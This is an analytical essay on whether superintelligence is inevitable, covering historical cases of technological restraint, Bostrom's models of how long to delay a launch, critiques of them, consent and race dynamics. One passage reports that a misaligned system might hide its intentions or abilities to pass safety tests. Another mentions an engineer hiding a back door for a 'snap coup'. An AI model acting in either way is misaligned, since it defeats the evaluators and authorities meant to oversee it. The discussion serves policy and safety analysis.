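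The harshness of competition also matters. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that this pressure varies with the structure of the international system. Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept firearms scarce for about 250 years, while no foreign power seriously threatened the country. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in Matthijs Maas's *No True Scotland*, similarly thought that technical change followed a more predictable path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome because capitalism channelled it.

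Competitors can also agree to change the rules they compete under. A factory that gave up child labour on its own might have lost business to one that did not, but a law binding both removed that disadvantage. The selection argument is strongest where no authority can bind the competitors, which fits states much better than companies.

Superintelligence fits the first step of the argument less well than it seems to, because the advantage has to go to the adopter, and a system that escapes its makers' control gives them no lead over anyone. Grace argues that if such a system would very probably destroy the world, it is as useless to its builders as a machine that spreads caviar on roads, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. This is right about the final product, but developers may misjudge the risk, and each of the less capable systems along the way earns money.

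Selection also needs repeated trials. Armies learned to value rifles by watching other armies lose without them. Nobody has ever lost to a superintelligence, so today's leaders are acting on what they expect one to do for its owner. Competition gives them strong reasons to adopt AI that has already proved useful, but the pressure to build superintelligence comes from a prediction that they can be persuaded to abandon.

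### The record of restraint

If competition always pushed valuable technologies forward, people would rarely have slowed them down or given them up. Grace lists many that seem to her to have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, fracking, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

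Maas gathered further cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog. Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, known as "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments at least seriously considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas also keeps a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

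Some apparent cases of technological restraint will probably turn out to have other explanations. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s and then nearly vanished. Weak batteries may explain this just as well as buyers' belief that petrol engines were more masculine. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. The programme had been disappointing, so ending it doesn't show that DARPA could have resisted a successful one.

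Four cases for which the facts are clearer show what restraint has depended on.

**Human cloning.** In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nearly thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. Human cloning is probably biologically possible, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. A clinic could hide the laboratory work, but a genetic test of the child would expose the result. States gave up very little by refusing the technology because it has little strategic value. A clone would take twenty years to grow up and would then be about as useful as any other adult.

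**Germline editing** means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. A country that used it to produce healthier or cleverer citizens might gain a great deal, though only after a generation. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement. The work is easy to conceal, and restraint lasted only about six years after scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no race followed. The norm survived this breach because the two edited children endangered nobody else, whereas a single superintelligence might endanger many people.

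Nuclear power has large economic value, and power stations are impossible to hide. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023, while France went on getting most of its electricity from nuclear power. Both fear and high costs slowed construction. Neither Italy nor Germany has fallen to a rival as a result, so a state can turn down a valuable technology for decades and survive. But the world never gave up nuclear power, and more than 400 reactors are running today.

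The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and has kept to that decision since. The convention that bans them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992. Biological weapons were of doubtful strategic value to states that already had nuclear weapons, because germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. The Soviet Union built them anyway, and its laboratories looked enough like ordinary medical ones to keep the programme hidden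 for well over a decade.

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), by a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, cites cloning, germline engineering and advanced bioweapons as precedents, technologies that humanity has chosen not to develop or has stopped advancing. Bioweapons are a poor example because of the Soviet programme, but the other cases show that people sometimes turn down what they could build. In none of these cases, however, did every capable party give up work that was both very valuable to the builder and easy to hide, which a permanent ban on superintelligence might require. Nuclear weapons come closest in value. Nine states have them, although most governments that considered them decided against them, even without the international control of atomic energy that the failed Baruch Plan proposed.

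### Why history undercounts abandoned technologies

Inventions leave behind factories, patents and wreckage, but a decision not to build something may leave only a memo in a closed archive. As a made-up example, if people built half of the feasible technologies they seriously considered, and historians know of 90% of those built but only 20% of those abandoned, then 82% of the technologies historians know of would be ones that were built. The true figures may differ, but it is hard to dispute that the historical record overstates how often people build the technologies they consider.

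Hindsight makes restraint easy to overlook. When a government drops a promising weapon, later writers tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the government would have raced to build it if it could. Sometimes they are right. But if every case of restraint is explained as good engineering judgement, no case can count as evidence against inevitability. Failures of arms control are also more memorable than bombs that were never built.

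*No True Scotland* extends the point to older societies. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, higher than almost anything in Rome at the time, but lightning eventually burned them down. Past technology survives only where it was made of stone. Maas argues that historians should therefore count evidence from premodern societies rather than dismiss them as not truly technological. The argument is reasonable for the general question of how many paths technology can take, but it has less bearing on whether companies and states in an arms race can hold back, because most premodern societies faced weaker competition.

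The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because secret violations leave few traces. If one Soviet scientist had not defected in 1989, biological weapons might have looked like a successful case of restraint for longer. We also can't estimate how common restraint is from a list compiled by searching for examples of it, since such a list leaves out the technologies that went ahead. The record shows that restraint happens, including with technologies that people at the time thought inevitable, but it doesn't provide a success rate that anyone could apply to AI.

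### Inevitability as a story

Some critics think that people believe superintelligence is inevitable more because of their position than because of evidence. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman presents an Intelligence Age as the next in a series after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age. He also reduces decades of disputed research and enormous investment to the words "deep learning worked". In Barkett's reading, such phrases make the choices of particular firms and investors look like a historical development that nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

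Barkett's reading fits Altman better than Amodei. Barkett's main evidence from Amodei is a passage about where humanity was already heading, but that passage is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei says humanity tends toward them statistically "if not inevitably". Even Altman lists "human will" among the things that pave the path. Barkett acknowledges that the study covers two texts and has no evidence of how readers responded to them, so it cannot show that the story has persuaded anyone.

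A motive for making a claim is not evidence against it. Companies that sell AI benefit if investors think its advance is certain and regulators think resistance is pointless. But Yudkowsky, who does not sell AI and fears superintelligence, also once thought a halt was impossible.

The more serious concern is that believing superintelligence is inevitable may help make it so. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to create superintelligent machines, because they had so much to gain. Fisher and Severini observe that anyone who accepts such a view has a reason to join the race, and that each new entrant makes the view look more justified. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (*Technology and Society* magazine, 2026) opens with a related remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology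 may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. A developer who thinks rivals are certain to proceed sees little point in holding back, much as each passenger on James's train sat still because they expected the others to. This kind of inevitability is real, but it could end if expectations changed.

### Whether AI is different

Defenders of inevitability can accept most of this history and still argue that AI is unlike the technologies people gave up, because it is worth far more money, it gets cheaper every year, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Maas largely agrees. When one party held back on its own, the technology often took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, or a single institution controlled it, or the public loathed it. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas judges these features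 absent or weaker in AI.

Commercial value is the strongest part of the reply. Nobody made a fortune from partial progress on a biological weapon, whereas every improvement in AI can become a product. Valuable opportunities are sometimes neglected, though AI is hardly one of them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A more relevant objection is that the profits come from today's AI systems and their near successors. Aguirre argues that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it wants from AI that stays below the superhuman level. If so, banning superintelligence would mean giving up less income than banning AI. But firms that kept improving permitted systems would also keep moving closer to forbidden ones.

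Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a training run needs. This affects how long restraint could last more than whether it could begin. A halt might be feasible now but much harder in twenty years, unless governments tightened it as training runs came to need fewer chips.

The ease of copying AI models matters mainly after somebody has built a superintelligence. A state that wants a second nuclear weapon must produce more uranium or plutonium, while a thief who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. This makes the creation of a superintelligence very hard to undo, but it does not make the first one easier to build from nothing. Copying could help indirectly if published or stolen models just short of superintelligence gave many more groups a place to start.

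AI is harder to restrain than anything on Grace's or Maas's lists, and a permanent worldwide ban would have no real precedent. But this does not show that superintelligence is inevitable. Governments have delayed valuable technologies for decades, sometimes without a treaty, and those that host the leading developers have not yet seriously tried to delay superintelligence. Whether they could verify and enforce a halt depends on practical questions about chips, inspections and rival powers.

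## The case for building: what delay costs and how much risk is worth taking

Governments that can delay superintelligence still have to decide whether the benefits of delay outweigh the harms. About 62 million people die each year, most of them from ageing and disease. An aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, this prospect can justify accepting a high risk that superintelligence kills everyone.

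The argument depends on superintelligence speeding up medical research enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing, for example by regrowing the neurons that people with Alzheimer's have lost. It also depends on the person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by what it does for people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and sets aside what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

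Bostrom prefers to compare people deciding whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient considering surgery. Some writers compare building it to Russian roulette, but he thinks this is wrong because somebody who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence will still die.

### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left (roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30). With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If that rate stayed constant, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

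If a launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The highest acceptable risk depends entirely on the ratio between remaining life expectancy with and without superintelligence. If superintelligence raised it only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Some opponents of AI had denied this.

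The 97% figure is a break-even point, at which a person accepts a 97% chance of dying at once for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years instead of 40. It comes from comparing launching now only with never launching, so it does not imply that people should launch at 97% risk if waiting could cut the risk to 50%.

The model also assumes that everybody shares in the gains. A commenter on Bostrom's paper doubts this, because the rich or a few countries might keep the new medicine to themselves. If only a tenth of the population received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would fall to 77%. But the other nine-tenths would gain nothing, so for them any risk would be too high.

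Failure could also be worse than death, a possibility Bostrom's models leave out. Another commenter worries that a few powerful people might align superintelligence to themselves and hold everyone else in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the good outcome is good, the threshold for acceptable risk would be 49%.

### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's timing model uses these quantities:

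- $m_0$ is a person's yearly risk of death before launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- $m_1$ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, set at 1/1400, or about 0.07%.
- $p_0$ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- $r$ is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction $g$ each year, then $r = -\ln(1-g)$.
- $t$ is the number of years until launch, and $t^*$ is the best choice of $t$.

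A launch at time $t$ therefore has a probability $p_0e^{-rt}$ of killing everyone, and a person alive today can expect to live for

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

more years. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of $E(t)$ to zero gives the best waiting time:

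$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

Equivalently, people should wait until the risk has fallen to the threshold $p^*=(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$, and then launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, $r$ is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the danger from AI by about two percentage points, but ordinary causes would kill about 2% of the people waiting, so from then on waiting loses more lives than it saves.

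If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it takes about 9.4 years to reach the threshold. If it starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, it takes about eight months. If it starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%. The risk is already below that, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

Launching is still dangerous after waiting for the best moment. In the first two cases, there is almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

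The best waiting times for other values are as follows:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

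Launching early makes sense when safety progress is fast, because researchers soon remove most of the danger, and also when it is slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. With an initial risk of 50%, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, it is best not to wait at all.

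The waiting time therefore depends heavily on $r$, which nobody knows. Two people who agree that the risk today is 50% could disagree about whether to launch now or in ten years because one expects alignment research to go faster. The model also assumes that $r$ is constant and that research continues during the wait. A halt that also stopped safety research would bring all the harms of delay without making a later launch safer.

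### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the thirtieth century has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate, $\rho$. Bostrom's middle value is 3% a year. Discounting makes a life of 1,400 years much less valuable relative to one of 40, so there is less reason to hurry. The waiting formula becomes

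$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+\rho+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between now and never. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on Bostrom and Amodei, Haggstrom is alarmed that launching immediately can be the best choice even when the risk of doom is 95%. That result comes from the undiscounted model with no safety progress. With 3% discounting and nothing else changed, the best choice in the model at that level of risk is never to launch.

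Life after superintelligence might also be better, which makes an early launch more attractive. If each year would be twice as good as a year now, the acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching rises further, from 44% to 72%. But even an infinitely good life afterwards wouldn't always justify launching immediately. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, it would still be better to wait whenever the risk is above 34%. The better that life would be, the more it matters that people survive to reach it, and in such cases waiting improves their chances.

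A better quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the optimal wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life afterwards is only longer. If life is also twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Many people are also averse to gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He models this by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life to the power 0.74, so that its value rises less than proportionally with its length. The exponent comes from health economics research, which typically finds values between 0.65 and 0.85. Somebody with these preferences would refuse the coin flip unless winning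 multiplied their remaining lifespan by at least about 2.6.

The table adds these changes one at a time:

| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
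| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that none of these changes overturns the basic result. That is fair for the middle column, where the recommended wait stays between about seven and eleven years, but less fair for the last column, where a 3% discount rate changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting almost three decades. When safety progress is slow, the recommended wait depends on preferences that people have rarely had to think about.

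The estimates of risk aversion are also a weak guide here, because researchers can only have asked about lifespans that respondents could imagine. Many people might say that 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, and anyone who thinks so should refuse to launch at any risk above 50%.

### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date for superintelligence differs from person to person. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch, but most 90-year-olds would not live that long. People who are poor or in constant pain have less to lose if superintelligence kills everyone and more to gain if it goes well. Bostrom infers that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require, superintelligence should come sooner.

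Poor countries have younger populations, but this doesn't give them a reason to prefer waiting, because their people still have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, though the gap in average remaining years is smaller.

This argument depends on who counts as worst off. Counting those with the fewest years left gives priority to the old and favors an earlier launch, while counting those who have lived the fewest years gives priority to the young and favors a later one. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim to the drug just for having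 lived fewer years.

The view most favourable to delay is what Bostrom calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. The old would then have little to gain from superintelligence, and the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom replies that very old age seems unappealing because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

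The study shows that old people value their lives even when they are ill, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom thinks such family concerns roughly cancel out, since the young also love their parents and grandparents. There may be as many young people who care about the old as the reverse, but a parent who would die for a child does not usually want the child to risk death in return.

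### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models above let safety research proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system capable enough to launch, because they could study the real thing and use its abilities to help with the work. He therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and deployment on a large scale. (The paper draws no firm line between AGI and superintelligence.)

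In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when AGI arrives. Given the discounting, quality and risk aversion described above, it is then best to pause for 1.3 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 20%. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 5.7 years if it starts at 99%.

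Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur across scenarios because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows at those points. The model therefore supports the general advice to pause while safety work is going well and launch when it slows down, but the specific lengths depend on his assumed schedule. Nobody has yet measured how much easier it is to make a superintelligence safe when it is available for study.

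If people can also speed up Phase 1, the best plan in the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, is to skip the five years of development, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Superintelligence would arrive five years sooner, but the risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom bases his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" on this result. It means that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be prepared to slow down just before they deploy it.

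The advice depends on developers actually pausing. If they hurried through Phase 1 and then launched without stopping, the risk in this scenario would be 50%, compared with 39% if they had neither hurried nor paused. Bostrom puts any developer's current lead at a few months, so rivalry could easily prevent a pause of more than a year. The model also assumes that hurrying doesn't harm later safety work. If researchers need those five years to develop the methods they will apply to the finished system, they will learn less from it when it arrives early.

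Bostrom adds safety tests to his last model. Nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and seven levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Developers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. After each result, the developers update their beliefs and decide whether to launch or keep working.

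With testing, the launch date depends on the results instead of being set in advance. Launch comes early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, where AGI is available now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The overall benefit is never more than about 4%, partly because the tests are so crude that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

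Real tests could be even less informative, because the model assumes that the system being tested doesn't try to influence the result. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation and hide its intentions or abilities. He says that research, some of it by Anthropic, suggests that present systems are beginning to develop such awareness. If dangerous systems were more likely to pass than safe ones, a series of passes could be a reason for alarm. Tests are also worthless if executives have already decided to launch, a point Bostrom also makes.

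### When future generations count

The impersonal view leads to very different advice, and Bostrom was one of the first to say so. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its future, while lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. It would therefore be worth waiting up to ten million years for that reduction in risk.

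Haggstrom quotes a similar claim from a 2013 paper in which Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The contrast with the 2026 paper reflects a change of ethical assumption more than a change of mind about the facts. According to *Superintelligence 27*, his 2014 book already made the point that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die.

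The impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because other dangers could destroy humanity in the meantime. A simple model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, weighs this state risk against the transition risk of superintelligence. With a yearly background hazard $h$ and a transition risk $p(t)$, the chance of surviving both, $e^{-ht}(1-p(t))$, is greatest when

$$\frac{-p'(t)}{1-p(t)}=h.$$

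The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe transition. Waiting is worthwhile as long as this rate is greater than the background hazard $h$. If the transition risk falls at a constant proportional rate $r$, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches $h/(h+r)$.

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the transition risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the transition risk is just under 1%. This takes about 38 years starting from 50% and 29 years starting from 20%, compared with 9.4 years and eight months in Bostrom's timing model. The two formulas are almost the same. Nearly all of the difference in waiting time comes from the hazard, which is 2.5% a year for an individual and 0.1% for the species in this example.

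The impersonal case for patience therefore depends on humanity being fairly safe without superintelligence. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as other powerful technologies spread. If it were 1% a year, the acceptable transition risk would be nearly 9%. If it never fell below some fixed level above zero, some other disaster would eventually destroy humanity, so a permanent ban would be a mistake however dangerous superintelligence was. On this view, defenders of relinquishment would have to argue that people can drive the background risk towards zero without superintelligence.

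Binder's rule also implies that safety research can backfire. A government that fears a nuclear attack may act as if $h$ were 1% a year, although the danger to the whole species is much smaller. It would hold off on launching a superintelligence with a 15% chance of causing extinction, but would launch if a new safety technique cut that chance to 5%. That launch would still be far too early for humanity as a whole.

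Lives saved are also important in other models of the same trade-off. Bostrom describes one from 2024 by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Faster growth alone justifies only limited risk, because extra consumption matters less as people get richer. If the AI also reduces mortality, the planner can accept a much greater total risk.

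### Whether only existing people matter

Many of Bostrom's readers rejected the person-affecting premise. One asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. The politicians would surely call it a catastrophe, even though no existing person's life would be shorter. The same reader pointed out that, by this argument, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, a gamble that people alive today would not be glad they had taken.

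Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical outlook, like a party in a parliament, and that working out what each part implies on its own is useful. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. For example, they spend far more on amenities for people alive now than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave large debts to their successors.

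This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but a weaker defence of acting on it, because people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction. Another reader tested the effect of a small concern for the future by assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations and wait as long as that allowed. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

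For every level of risk in Bostrom's basic timing table, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years, and often by 10 to 20, as long as there was some safety progress. Giving up half of life expectancy delayed it by at least 28 years. Without safety progress, the sacrifice achieves nothing. So the case for an early launch depends on people giving the future almost no weight. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive, but would make a moderate sacrifice to keep humanity going, should in many cases want a delay of a decade or more.

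In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of doom can also stand for the share of people whom superintelligence is expected to kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find it monstrous to choose the second outcome deliberately, but it is better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could rebuild. The premise leaves out this difference too, so anyone who thinks it matters already cares about more than the lifespans of existing people.

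Haggstrom objects that the analysis also ignores most of what existing people want. Many want their country, their language or the human race to outlast them. A version of the person-affecting view that counted these wishes would support much more caution. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences, but says that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has set aside and may never write.

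### Longer lives without superintelligence

Delay would do less harm if people could live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine doubled average remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the wait in the timing model for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years. In Bostrom's more extreme example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, since no more of them would die during that wait than would die now in less than ten years.

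He also tests a case in which mortality drops to the level he expects from superintelligence as soon as AGI is available. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a 3% discount rate, and to about 15 years with a 1.5% rate. Several readers complained that he treats this case as a variation on the main model and never estimates how likely it is. They have a point, because a large investment in research on ageing is an obvious alternative to taking a 20% risk of extinction, and a comparison that leaves it out makes launching look better than it is.

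Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but notes that it has been slow. Clinical trials take years, and new treatments take longer still to reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, and he sees this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

Some readers suggested preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later technology could revive them. If this worked for half of all deaths, it would lengthen the wait about as much as doubling life expectancy would. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that present methods preserve enough of the brain and have done so for decades. But hardly anyone has signed up, and he sees formidable social obstacles.

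Delay could also give people time to become wiser or more capable. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide humanity through the transition. Other critics would rather use limited AI systems to help people reason and cooperate better, without building anything that acts on its own. They accuse Bostrom of offering a false choice between superintelligence and a humanity that never improves.

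The timing model does leave this out, because its rate of safety progress is fixed whatever people do. If a wiser population could double that rate after 20 years, waiting would be worth more than the formula implies. But genetically engineered children need at least two decades to grow up, and at a yearly death rate of 2.5%, about 40% of people now alive would die in that time. On the person-affecting view, that is a heavy loss to accept for an uncertain improvement, though on the impersonal view the delay could easily be justified. Tools that improve reasoning within a few years are a better option on either view, because they don't require a long delay.

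### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and building superintelligence would put everyone on Earth in the patient's position. Haggstrom finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would give it, and expects most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

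When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that patients usually make the final decision about surgery but still benefit from an analysis of the risks. People can likewise study how different choices would affect different interests without settling who should choose. He added that the processes that determine the outcome will probably not be the most legitimate ones, so the practical question is how those involved can make small improvements.

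The reply shows that the models are compatible with a requirement of consent. But the surgery comparison is persuasive largely because the person who might die is the one who decides. A company that launched superintelligence at a 19% risk of extinction to maximise average life expectancy would be more like a surgeon who operated on strangers without asking them because they would live longer on average. Even if 60% of people voted to accept the risk, the other 40%, more than three billion, would face it against their will. A ban would also impose on people, since it would condemn some who would gladly have taken the chance.

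Haggstrom's most personal charge is that Bostrom can advance a reckless conclusion and then defend himself by saying he was only exploring an assumption. The charge has some basis. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Yet he also states unconditionally in the paper that surgery is the appropriate analogy. When a reader predicted that people would quote such lines as an argument for acceleration, Bostrom called that plausible and said that staying "on message" was not his strength.

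## Whether it is better to build first than to let a rival do so

A developer that pauses before launching, as Bostrom advises, gives its rivals time to launch first. Many people who think superintelligence is dangerous therefore conclude that they should build it before somebody worse does. Companies use this argument to explain why they stay at the frontier of AI research, and some American officials use it to call for a national crash programme.

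### The premises

Whether "we" are a company or a country, the argument runs as follows:

1. If we don't build superintelligence, somebody else will.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. We would build it more safely than our rivals, or put it to better use.
4. So we should try to be first.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that our joining the race won't make it much more dangerous. Suppose that if a careful company stays out, the winner has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company enters, it has a 25% chance of winning, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. If the rivals' risk stayed at 20%, the company's entry would lower the overall risk to 17.5%. But if the extra competition pushed the rivals' risk above about 23%, its entry would increase the overall risk.

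The claim that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway is more plausible for a company than for a superpower. A company usually has several rivals that would carry on without it, while the United States has very few, and they respond to what it does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In the United States, however, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI in 2024, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A country that races to beat a hesitant rival may cause that rival to start racing too.

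Both sides can claim that they would use superintelligence better, but even a government that is right about this could lose power after building it. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system, perhaps an engineer who has hidden a back door in it, overthrows the existing authorities. Good intentions also make no difference if the builder loses control of the system.

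### Whether a small lead becomes decisive

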